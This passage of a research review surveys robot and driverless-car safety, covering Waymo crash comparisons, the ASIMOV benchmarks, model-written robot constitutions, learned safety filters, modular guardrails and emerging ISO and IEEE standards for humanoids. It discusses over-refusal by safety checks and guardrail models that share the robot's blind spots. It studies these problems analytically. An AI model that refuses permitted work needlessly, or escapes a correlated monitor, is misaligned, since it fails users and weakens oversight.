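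The existing definitions could arguably cover these cases. ISO 26262 calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", and a regulator could judge a doubling of pedestrian deaths unacceptable on those grounds. Koopman and Widen anticipate this argument, but they say the standard should state such requirements openly because companies have a strong incentive to read it in whatever way makes compliance cheapest.

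Waymo makes a different argument, that delaying deployment does harm. It cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which deploying cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a reason against any constraint that delays a life-saving system, but it does not settle whether pedestrians should bear more risk so that other people bear less.

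The proposal's main weakness is that it has no rule for choosing between conflicting constraints. For example, pulling into a cycle lane to let an ambulance through helps the patient but endangers cyclists, and both have a claim to be heard. The objection to averages is still convincing, because the fire-engine cases and the pedestrian example describe real concerns that a total cannot show. Koopman and Widen call their definitions the start of a discussion.

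### How often driverless cars crash

Waymo has published crash figures for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in the Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

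The figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault. For the human baseline, Waymo uses police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

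Waymo is assessing its own product here, although it uses crash reports that the law requires and lets others download the data. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, released an independent check. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles driven by humans.

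Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contact, whereas human drivers often do not report minor bumps to the police. The three researchers therefore read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' vehicles. They excluded incidents that were not crashes, or that happened off public roads or under manual control. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

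Sixty-four of those crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on just two Waymo crashes.

In two-vehicle crashes, Teoh and colleagues counted two cases in which a Waymo car ran into the vehicle ahead and 13 in which another vehicle ran into the Waymo car from behind. A rule like RSS should produce this pattern, though we can't tell from the figures which rules Waymo's software follows. *Data* mentions a fatal crash in September 2025 that illustrates the difference between causing a crash and being in one. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. Crash statistics include the Waymo car,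 but under RSS it would not be responsible unless it had, for example, braked harder than the assumed limit.

The choice of baseline greatly affects the numbers. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes and its weighting towards busy streets probably explain part of the gap, and the two studies cover different areas and years. Both studies found that Waymo's rate in the city was lower than the human rate, by 76% and 90%, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

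Human averages also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider the average a legitimate baseline, but it doesn't show how well people could drive. A more demanding baseline uses insurance claims for newer cars with modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises such a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury. The insurer Swiss Re led the comparison in collaboration with Waymo.

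Empty cars explain some of the reduction in injuries. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that Teoh and colleagues counted, so fewer people could get hurt. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Waymo also reports far fewer airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in the car.

There is much less evidence on deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one in 50 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to test its fatality rate statistically. Its baseline comparison also does not cover motorways or appreciable snow.

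These results also don't transfer to other companies. Waymo publishes its mileage, but its competitors publish little or none, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate the competitors' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage but cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, described Waymo's cars as safer "on a limited scale". The institute's researchers add that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a driverless service safe.

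### What a general-purpose robot could borrow

The maker of a general-purpose robot could also publish its assumptions. For the robot with the knife, the list might state how fast a hand can move towards the blade, how quickly the arm can stop, and how often the camera mistakes a knife for something harmless. A buyer with small children could see that the robot relied on an adult's behaviour. Regulators could compare these figures between robots, as they could compare following distances between cars.

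Assigning responsibility would be much harder for a general-purpose robot than for a car. RSS can treat some crashes as another driver's fault because drivers have passed a test and share rules about lanes and right of way, but a toddler who grabs a blade has broken no such rule. If the robot's maker could exclude the grab as unreasonable behaviour, the robot would count as safe in the situation that worries parents.

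A stated domain would help too, and the maker could begin with a small one, such as kitchens with no children present. The robot would then have to notice when a child walked in, and it couldn't rely on a map for this, as a car can to stay off the motorway. The domain would have to cover tasks as well as places, because a kitchen may be suitable for washing up but not for deep-frying.

Success is also unusually easy to measure for cars. Nearly every trip is the same task, a crash is nearly always bad, and governments already record both crashes and miles driven. Comparing robots with people in the home would require injuries and working hours for each chore, recorded the same way for both, but most small cuts are never recorded. Adding all the chores together would simplify the count but bring back Koopman and Widen's objection, because a robot could lower a family's total injuries by taking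 over the work on ladders while causing more cut fingers in the kitchen than the family did.

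## Foundation models and hazards that depend on context, 2023 to 2026

Contextual hazards depend on the situation and on what objects mean to people, as well as on positions, speeds and forces. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of a household robot laying a blanket over a space heater and serving peanuts to a guest with a nut allergy. Blankets and peanuts, unlike car crashes, are harmless in most settings, and the robot can do both tasks without hitting anyone, dropping anything or pressing too hard.

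Specialist robots rarely meet such hazards because the designer has chosen the objects in advance. An arm that only handles car doors will never pick up a blanket. Robots that use foundation models lack that protection. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs. In some robots, a model such as RT-2, from 2023, turns images and instructions directly into movements. In others, a language model works as a planner, breaking a request such as "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen" into skills the robot already has, such as moving to a place or grabbing an object. In both designs, the user's request determines which objects come together.

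A collision filter doesn't distinguish a blanket on a heater from a blanket on a box of the same size. Listing every common-sense rule by hand looks infeasible, so researchers have tried to derive the rules from hospital records, people's votes, language models and recordings of failures.

### A benchmark built from injuries

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints that are too numerous to list. Its examples include keeping a soft toy off a hot stove and carrying a wine glass upright. The Google DeepMind team built a benchmark, ASIMOV, to test whether a model recognises instructions that would break such constraints.

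The team made most of the picture questions from ordinary video frames of robots and people doing chores. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, suggested something dangerous to add, such as a chainsaw on the table. An image generator added it to the frame, and the vision-language model then wrote several contexts and instructions for the new scene. The same picture can therefore have different right answers. Grasping the chainsaw to cut off a table leg is reasonable for a robot demolishing a wooden structure but alarming for a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

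For the injury questions, the team used 338,265 cases that American emergency departments recorded in 2023. A language model generated scenarios set just before an injury, along with actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one scenario, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline and the instruction is not to use the guard.

People decided the labels for only part of the test. The validation set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels, while the training set has about 2.9 million instructions and no human labels. The voters judged whether an instruction was undesirable, which is broader than unsafe because it includes preferences. A model can therefore score lower because its preferences differ from the voters', and the score can't be converted into a number of injuries.

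Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, both old models by 2026, gave the same answers as people to about 90% of the injury questions. Gemini matched people's answers on 83.6% of the whole benchmark, where guessing would match about half.

Even a robot that judged both dangerous and harmless instructions correctly 90% of the time would be hard to live with at home. If it received 1,000 instructions, 10 of them dangerous, it would refuse 9 of the dangerous ones and carry out 1. It would also refuse 99 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes. Many owners would look for a way to switch the safety check off.

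### Rules of conduct written by a model

Sermanet and colleagues also used the scenes to generate what they call a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that the developer places before each question to the model. For each imagined danger, the model wrote a rule to prevent it, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. An automatic process then merged long lists of these rules, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with a rule already accepted.

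Next, the model generated a situation in which a rule would give a bad result, amended the rule to cover it, and repeated the process. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a robot that followed it strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. Under the amended law, the robot must minimise harm, which is closer to how doctors weigh risk against benefit.

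The team compared 339 constitutions, some of them written by people. It tested each one normally, and again after telling the model to reverse its sense of good and bad while still obeying its constitution. A high score in the reversed test means that the good answers come from the rules and not just from the model. These four results show the pattern:

| Constitution | Length (characters) | Normal | Reversed | Average |
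|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The team's headline figure, 84.3%, is an average of the normal and reversed tests. In the normal test, the model scored only about four points higher with a constitution of 128 rules, nearly 300,000 characters long, than with none. The comparison isn't quite fair, because without a constitution the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which the team considers more ambiguous than whether it breaks a given rule.

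A two-line constitution did slightly better than the very long one when the model's own values were sound. The detailed rules helped most when those values were unreliable, because a model can check a rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" without deciding what is good.

In a live demonstration, people showed the model a table over a video call and asked whether an instruction broke its rules. The model allowed cutting a banana with a knife and rejected using the knife on a hand. On other occasions, it rejected cutting the banana because bananas are fragile, and rejected cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing, a rule that would prevent a robot from making the workshop organisers' omelette.

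Sermanet and colleagues regard the egg as a moral question on which people differ, and don't propose a universal constitution. One generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. This would severely limit a household robot but might suit a healthcare building, so the team wants people to edit the rules for each place. The team also reports that a robot could reject instructions that broke its constitution. But the percentages come from answers to questions, so they don't measure whether a robot can carry out a task safely, such as holding the knife without dropping it.

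### Harder questions about danger

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, with 319 text scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images. Five people rated each text scenario and video, and the team dropped items on which the raters disagreed too much. This makes the remaining answers more reliable, but it also removes cases where people judge risk differently, which are the hardest for a single definition of safety to cover.

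Three leading models from September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of the text scenarios on average. Models were less accurate at judging how an action would change the danger, where the top ones scored about 74%. Some models were also worse at recognising the risk on video than in text, with accuracy 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1. The smaller, faster models that would suit a robot's onboard computer generally did worse than the large ones.

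The raters also marked the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented each injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of that moment were off by 0.75 seconds on average. The blade in the three rooms moves nearly 19 centimetres in that time, and the hand is 20 centimetres away.

The image questions tested whether a model took account of the robot's body. The model might be told that the robot must use two arms for objects between 10 and 20 kilograms and cannot lift anything heavier, and then have to point to the objects the robot may pick up. Pointing to any forbidden object counted as a violation. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, and errors about the gripper's shape and type were the most common.

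Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 more examples, which taught it to list every object and check each one against the rule before answering. It broke the constraints less often than any of the leading models, so part of the problem seems to have been a lack of relevant training. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are better evidence of which skills are hard than of how well a robot would do today.

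In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements don't adequately measure whether a model understands a hazard. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about a longer sequence. Sequences matter because switching on a heater may be harmless until a blanket is put on it later.

### A filter that learns what a spill looks like

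Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, tested a learned notion of danger on a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A rule against contact is useless here because the arm has to touch the bag, and it would be extremely difficult to write equations for a soft bag full of loose sweets.

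The team kept the central idea of reachability analysis, which is to find the states from which failure has become unavoidable, but replaced the parts that engineers normally write by hand. One neural network, called a world model, compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and predicts how z will change after each action a. Another network supplies a margin ℓ(z), which is negative once sweets have spilled. It learns this from images that people have labelled as failures or not. The filter then learns a value V:

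V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)] }

Here z′ is the predicted next state and E is an average over the model's predictions. V is negative if the model predicts a spill even when the robot takes the best available actions. This can happen while all the sweets are still in the bag, for example just after the arm has yanked up the closed end. The filter takes over from the robot's usual policy when V falls below a small positive threshold, which leaves some room for error.

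The new formula averages over the outcomes the model predicts, whereas the classical calculation assumes an imaginary opponent. Nakamura and colleagues note that a designer could use a more cautious measure than the average. They had to approximate V because the latent state is too large for an exact solution. Even an exact solution would assure safety only relative to the data behind the world model and the labels.

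The data for the arm consisted of 1,300 recordings. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, an operator picked up the bag without a spill in 150, and an operator spilled sweets in the other 150. People still decided what was unsafe, but by labelling images instead of writing a formula.

The team wanted a policy that would fail often, so it trained one on demonstrations in which an operator lifted the bag by its closed end. The sweets stayed in during the demonstrations because the team had sealed the opening from the inside, but the policy regularly spilled them when the bag was open. In 15 runs with the filter and 15 without it, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, though about 26% of the filtered runs still ended in one. These figures fit a drop from 11 runs with a spill to 4. If the filter made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 3%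 of the time, so the effect is probably real, but 15 runs per condition are too few to establish its size.

The spills also became smaller. Without the filter, the policy often spilled about 85% of the bag's contents. With it, all but one of the runs that still spilled lost less than 5%. The filter didn't interfere with a well-trained policy. When a person steered the arm by remote control, the filter blocked a sharp upward pull but only slowed a sideways movement.

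Counting the runs with spills treats one lost sweet the same as a whole bag, so it is useful to measure the amount spilled. Sinha and colleagues want safety tests to grade failures by severity. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, has a scale that could help. Level S3 covers limited unintended motion that stays within a predefined safety envelope and causes no injury or damage. S4 includes minor injury or damage, and S5 covers severe injury or death. The scale would separate spilled sweets from spilled boiling water, but somebody would still have to define the safety envelope for every new task.

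Nakamura and colleagues also tested the method on an ordinary collision problem, in which a simulated car had to avoid an obstacle. The car started from 250 positions where escape was possible. The filter that used images kept it safe in 240 cases, and a similar filter given the car's exact position did so in 246. When the team excluded right turns from the training data, the filter treated positions as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

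That gap in the data made the filter too cautious, but a gap could also make it too permissive. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot told to clean the kitchen should not mix bleach with ammonia. If nobody has labelled that mixture as a failure, a learned filter has no basis for intervening.

### From an object's label to a distance

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) connects scene understanding to safeguards on a robot's motion. It draws on research on safety filters and on three-dimensional maps that name objects, so that a rule can refer to a knife instead of just an obstacle. Kim and colleagues cite the paper in arguing that a purely physical filter cannot infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous.

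Kim and colleagues illustrate the connection with a robot carrying a hot pan from the stove when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children might reject the plan and leave the robot standing still with the pan in its hand. They would instead have the robot stay at least 1 metre from the child, compared with 0.3 metres for an ordinary collision risk. The robot then slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away. If it cannot keep that distance, it rejects the plan or asks a person. The example is imaginary, so the distances are not evidence of what would be safe.

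The barrier function used the same clearance to treat a knife differently from a sponge, but here the robot has to choose the value while it works. The unsafe set still consists of positions, and the pan's heat only makes it larger. The approach should work for hazards that distance can control, provided the robot recognises the pan and knows that it is hot. But distance doesn't help an allergic guest who is already eating peanuts, so the robot has to reject the plan to serve the bowl before acting on it.

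### When a robot feels unsafe

A robot can avoid every injury and still frighten people. Sinha and colleagues discuss this under human perception of safety and attribute part of it to movement that people find hard to interpret. Legible movement lets an observer guess the robot's goal early, while predictable movement matches what an observer expects once the goal is known. These aims can conflict. If a robot is reaching for the left of two mugs that stand side by side, a straight reach is the most predictable, but swinging the arm a little to the left shows the goal sooner.

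Developers train most robot foundation models to complete tasks, not to move in ways people can easily follow. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether better training could produce such movement or whether developers would have to steer the robot towards it while it runs. A robot could also explain what it is about to do, or ask when it is unsure. A user may still feel uneasy because nobody can readily explain what happens inside a large neural network.

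It is debatable whether a definition of safety should include fright and discomfort. A brief fright is not obviously an injury, and if discomfort alone made a robot unsafe, the same movement could be safe for one member of a family and unsafe for another. But a startled person may step backwards onto a stair or grab the robot's arm. Misplaced trust can also be dangerous, and Kim and colleagues include it under human-centred safety. Someone who has watched a robot pour tea correctly fifty times may stop checking whether a toddler is near the cup.

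Perceived safety is therefore worth measuring separately from injuries. Combining them would let a reassuring manner make up for dangerous behaviour.

### Permission to start

In *Initiation Safety*, a proposal from July, Meng and Cruz (2026) ask whether a robot should begin an interaction at all. They focus on the first social act that is hard to take back, such as a greeting, an uninvited grasp or a step into someone's space. Many robots calculate an engagement score from cues such as gaze and approach, and speak once it passes a fixed threshold. But a person who looks at a robot may not want to talk to it, for example because they are on the phone.

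The two researchers built an alternative on ARI, a humanoid robot from PAL Robotics, and placed it at a doorway. The robot first makes small movements that it can easily reverse, and it cannot speak during this stage:

| Level | What the person does | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is nearby | Stays still |
| 1 | Makes brief eye contact | Turns its head |
| 2 | Keeps paying attention and doesn't walk away | Turns its body |
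| 3 | Stays nearby for several seconds | Keeps facing the person |

Ten times a second, the software checks whether the robot may speak:

speak only if e ≥ τ(ρ) and level ≥ 2

The threshold τ depends on ρ, a setting that makes the robot bolder or more reserved. An operator can change ρ for a shop, a clinic or a home without retraining the robot.

Meng and Cruz replayed one recorded encounter under both rules. The robot would have spoken after about 3 seconds with the fixed threshold, but waited about 10 with the new rule. This shows that the new rule delays the greeting, but not that the person would have preferred the delay. Meng and Cruz propose a study in which people would rate the robot's behaviour while they are on the phone, in a conversation or open to being approached. The current system controls only speech, and they leave the decision to approach or reach for someone to later work.

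The small movements may also be less neutral than the proposal assumes, because some people will feel that a robot turning to face them has already started an interaction. Waiting is the wrong choice if a child is reaching for the stove, so a household robot would need an exception for urgent warnings. To apply that exception, it would still have to recognise danger.

Meng and Cruz ask whether the user, the deploying organisation, the platform or a regulator should control ρ. A home user may want early offers of help, while a clinic may want the robot to hold back. They also ask whether homes, shops and clinics each need their own safety case.

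### One spectrum or three kinds of safety

In their September 2026 paper, Sinha and colleagues sort risks by source. Contextual hazards arise from the situation. Misalignment means the robot's behaviour violates the values of the people it affects, even though the user meant no harm. Adversarial actors deliberately misuse or attack the robot.

In February, Kim and colleagues divided safety into three kinds, according to what the robot has to get right. Action safety means its movements stay within physical limits. Decision safety means its plan suits the situation. Human-centred safety means people find its behaviour predictable, understandable and trustworthy, so that physical, cognitive and social risks remain acceptable.

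Applied to the same events, the schemes give roughly these results:

| Event | Sinha and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The arm presses too hard on someone | Contextual hazard, mainly physical | Action safety |
| The robot leaves a blanket on a heater | Contextual hazard, mainly semantic | Decision safety |
| The robot crushes crisps while lifting the bag | Misalignment | Action or human-centred safety |
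| The user cannot tell where the arm is going | Misalignment | Human-centred safety |
| Someone orders the robot to hurt a person | Adversarial actor | Decision safety |

The crisps are the most awkward case to classify. Sinha and colleagues use them to show how a reasonable plan can still lead to an action the user dislikes. But a limit on grip force would also have protected the crisps, so an engineer could just as well treat the damage as a physical problem.

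Such cases support Sinha and colleagues' view that no clear line separates physical from semantic safety. They describe a spectrum with two axes, which are how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to follow. A blow from a robot arm hurts immediately in almost any setting, whereas a blanket on a heater is dangerous only because heaters get hot, and it may take half an hour to catch fire. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether one set of methods could cover the whole spectrum.

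Kim and colleagues argue that no single mechanism can cover all three of their kinds of safety in an open-ended environment. A physical filter acts quickly but cannot detect an inappropriate plan. A language model may detect the problem but reacts too slowly to prevent a collision, and its output sometimes includes made-up facts. A single network trained to handle everything would have few catastrophic failures to learn from in real recordings, and the tasks and people around the robot keep changing. Training the robot's own model to behave well helps in typical situations, but leaves nothing to stop the robot when the model is wrong.

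They therefore propose separate monitors and two gates that the robot cannot bypass. The decision gate reviews each plan and can reject it or ask the user for clarification. The action gate is a safety filter on the motor commands. Engineers could test or replace one part without retraining the rest.

The Skittles experiment is some evidence against drawing a firm boundary between mechanisms, because the same basic method handled both a simulated collision and a real spill. But a spill is an easy contextual hazard for a camera, since it is visible and happens within seconds. In the car simulation, Nakamura and colleagues limited the world model's predictions to 25 steps at a time, or 1.25 seconds, to keep them from drifting. A fire that starts half an hour later would be much harder to learn this way, and a guest's allergy doesn't appear in the image.

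Kim and colleagues make a good case that current mechanisms leave gaps. This does not establish their claim that modular guardrails are *necessary*, because future approaches could succeed where existing ones fail. They also rely on examples rather than an experiment comparing a modular robot with an integrated one. Even if they are right, one definition of safety could still apply to several mechanisms. In the hot-pan example, the decision gate and the action gate use different software to enforce the same distance from the child.

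The harder problem for both papers is what should check the robot. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a guardrail for a general-purpose robot may itself need to understand a very wide range of tasks and places. In practice, the guardrail would probably be another foundation model. Kim and colleagues concede that such a model may share training data with the robot's own model and make the same mistakes.

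Suppose the robot chooses a dangerous plan once in 100 tasks and the guardrail misses one dangerous plan in 100. If their errors are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in 10,000 tasks. If shared training causes the guardrail to miss half of the robot's dangerous plans, one gets through every 200 tasks. For a robot that does 20 tasks a day, a dangerous plan would get through every 500 days in the first case and every 10 days in the second.

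## Standards and law for humanoid and service robots, 2025 to 2026

Humanoids already work in some warehouses and factories, so standards committees and lawmakers cannot wait for researchers to agree on how to check that a general-purpose robot is safe. So far they have mostly kept separate rules for robots according to where they are used and what they are for, and have started new documents for robots that don't fit the existing categories.

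### The gap between three standards

In early 2025, ISO had no safety standard specifically for robots that walk around factories. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, the proposal for such a standard, describes the gaps in the closest existing ones. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks created when they move around. ISO 13482 covers movement and close contact, but not in factories. According to the proposal, companies were already using balancing robots at their sites.

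ISO approved the project in May 2025 as ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, with any number of legs, wheels or arms. Carole Franklin of A3, an American automation trade association, says in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, so the committee grouped robots by whether they can fall over when they lose power.

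Grouping robots by whether they balance is sensible, because the hazard comes from the balancing and has little to do with having a head. But it separates robots that look alike. A humanoid torso on a wide, stable wheeled base would probably belong under a separate draft, ISO 26058-1. The scope of that draft, given in ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, excludes balancing robots.

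ISO's new standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control, so a humanoid that someone steers remotely would be outside the standard even though it would fall just as hard. It also doesn't cover the hazards of dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. A planned second part will cover installing these robots for particular applications.

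By June 2026 the project had reached the committee draft stage, when national standards bodies comment on the text. It still needs a wider vote and final approval. Franklin gave May 2028 as the target publication date and called the three-year schedule fast. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part.

Novanta, a component maker that participates in the working group, describes the group's approach in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. The group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, since control software changes quickly. This should keep the standard from going out of date, but inspectors will need a way to test the outcomes, and no such test exists yet for a robot's balance.

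### Why cutting the power can hurt someone

When someone presses the emergency stop on a factory arm, the brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the work of an IEEE study group that examined what happens when a humanoid is stopped the same way. Even with every joint braked and the power off, the robot may topple if its pose is unbalanced.

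The study gives the average humanoid as 163 centimetres tall and 66 kilograms. A simple model gives an idea of how hard such a robot would land. Treat it as a stiff, uniform rod of mass m and length L that tips over about its feet. Its centre of mass drops by L/2, and the energy this releases turns into rotation:

mgL/2 = ½ (mL²/3) ω²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, ω is the speed of rotation on landing, and mL²/3 is the rod's moment of inertia. The top of the rod moves at ωL, so

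v_top = √(3gL)

If the average humanoid fell like a rigid rod, its head would land at about 6.9 metres per second and the fall would release about 530 joules. In the earlier factory example, an arm was allowed to hit a person's chest at 0.48 metres per second. A real robot would bend as it fell, so its head would probably land at a different speed, but braking the joints makes it behave more like the rod.

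The rod takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor from a lean of five degrees. An alert adult might step aside in that time, but a toddler or someone in a wheelchair might not. The fall reaches 1.63 metres from the robot's feet, and farther if the robot is holding something out. The factory formula for separation has no term for a fall because it assumes a stopped robot stays where it is. Stopping a humanoid that is carrying a knife may bring the blade closer to someone.

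The study group sketched a scale of what a robot might do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything |
| 1 | Brakes to take energy out of the movement |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it |
| 3 | Looks at its surroundings, then moves to a safe state as quickly and safely as it can |
| 3-1 | Also keeps enough power in its joints to do this if the main supply fails |
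| 4 | Moves at all times in such a way that a collapse would not endanger anyone nearby |

Level 3 seems best in a crowded room, but it needs working cameras and planning software, either of which may be what failed. Level 4 avoids this problem because the robot doesn't have to react. But it would rule out some useful work, since a robot that must always be ready to fall away from people can hardly lean over a bed to help someone up.

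The group would rate a robot by the highest level it can reach, even if it sometimes responds at a lower one. That is generous for a safety rating, because a person standing next to the robot needs to know the worst it might do.

The way engineers rate safety functions also works poorly for balance. They usually count dangerous failures per hour, and for its most critical functions ISO 10218 typically requires a level called PL d, which allows fewer than one in a million hours. But a robot that loses its footing ten times an hour and recovers 999 times out of 1,000 will fall about once every 100 hours, even if no component fails. Prather and Keller therefore recommend measuring how often recoveries succeed, and they point to ISO 21448, the car standard for hazards that arise without a fault.

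Many safety standards require that a stop not introduce new hazards, but a humanoid may have to step sideways or swing an arm to stay upright, and those movements can create hazards. The group considers it impossible to eliminate the fall hazard of a robot that balances actively. The designer can only reduce the risk and judge whether what remains is acceptable, so the rule on stops is hard to apply literally.

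### ISO 13482 becomes a service robot standard

Outside industry, ISO is replacing its 2014 standard for personal care robots. BSI explains that the market has since grown and now includes many types of robot, each with its own hazards. The second edition will cover service robots in personal and professional use, so it could apply to robots in hotels as well as homes.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft that went to a vote that August, drops the clauses on robots that carry people. It adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts, and covers wearable robots in a separate chapter.

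The draft has a clause on autonomous decisions and actions, which follows the order of preference in ISO 12100. Two other clauses cover mental stress and people's awareness of the robot. ISO therefore treats at least some effects on the mind as safety matters, and a robot could fail to meet the draft's requirements without touching anyone. These clauses partly address the workshop organisers' example of the uneasy cook, although it would be hard to write the cook's own tolerance for a passing blade into a requirement.

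In other respects the draft is narrower than the 2014 edition. Its scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and no longer mentions domestic animals or property, so pets may have lost their protection. The draft also defines "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits. This definition can accommodate a robot that helps someone dress, but it leaves the hardest judgement, which contact to allow, to the company selling the robot.

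A footnote on ISO 13855, the standard on how fast people approach a machine, requires designers who use the standard's figures to consider whether they suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children". This is a fair warning about using the assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second in homes, since that figure came into robot safety from factories.

The draft also applies to a robot with multiple intended uses if one of those uses falls within its scope, so a home robot would still be covered if it also worked in a warehouse. But the draft excludes medical devices and the industrial robots that ISO 10218 covers, so the maker of a robot for home, medical and industrial use would need to follow several standards.

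Progress has been slow. The vote on the draft closed in November 2024, and ISO's entry for the final draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, gives 24 July 2025 as the date it was registered for formal approval. The new edition was still unpublished in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a French summary of a compliance guide for buyers. The guide covers five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots and reports that ISO had published none of them.

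### A common standard for the robots left over

ISO is also developing ISO 25874, which would set safety requirements for both industrial and service robots and so might appear to be the single standard that general-purpose robots need. The proposal, *Safety requirements common to industrial and service robotics*, cites "both gaps and overlaps" in today's standards that confuse developers of new robots. A second working draft dates from April 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*.

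The project covers less than its title suggests. It excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers, along with medical, military and flying robots. It would be a type-B standard, so any type-C standard for a particular kind of robot would take precedence. In effect, it would supply default rules for the remaining robots that have no standard of their own.

Read literally, the two drafts would exclude some general-purpose robots from the common standard, possibly including those with the most varied work. A humanoid that works in both a warehouse and a home would fall under ISO 13482 because of its work in the home. ISO 25874 would then exclude it because another standard covers it. The committee may well fix this before publication.

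### Classifying every robot by what it does

The IEEE study group reviewed existing standards and research on classification, stability and human-robot interaction. It also drew on a database of more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies. Its report makes a set of recommendations. According to The Robot Report, the group set out to find gaps, and the document is not itself a standard.

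The members who worked on classification declined to define "humanoid". They asked whether such a robot needs two legs, or a head, and concluded that any precise answer would be too restrictive. Counting every robot with some human-like feature would admit too many. They recommended a classification for all robots instead, based on three groups of features:

- Physical capability covers what the body can do. A robot fixed to the floor scores 0 for locomotion, one that takes steps to keep its balance scores 3, and one that can also grip a handrail scores 4.
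- Behaviour covers how the robot acts, including how much it learns and what it does after an emergency stop. A robot that only follows programmed rules scores 0 for learning. One governed throughout by a network that keeps learning scores 4.
- Application covers the job and the people nearby. A robot behind a fence scores 0 for the complexity of its interactions, and one among children or patients scores 4.

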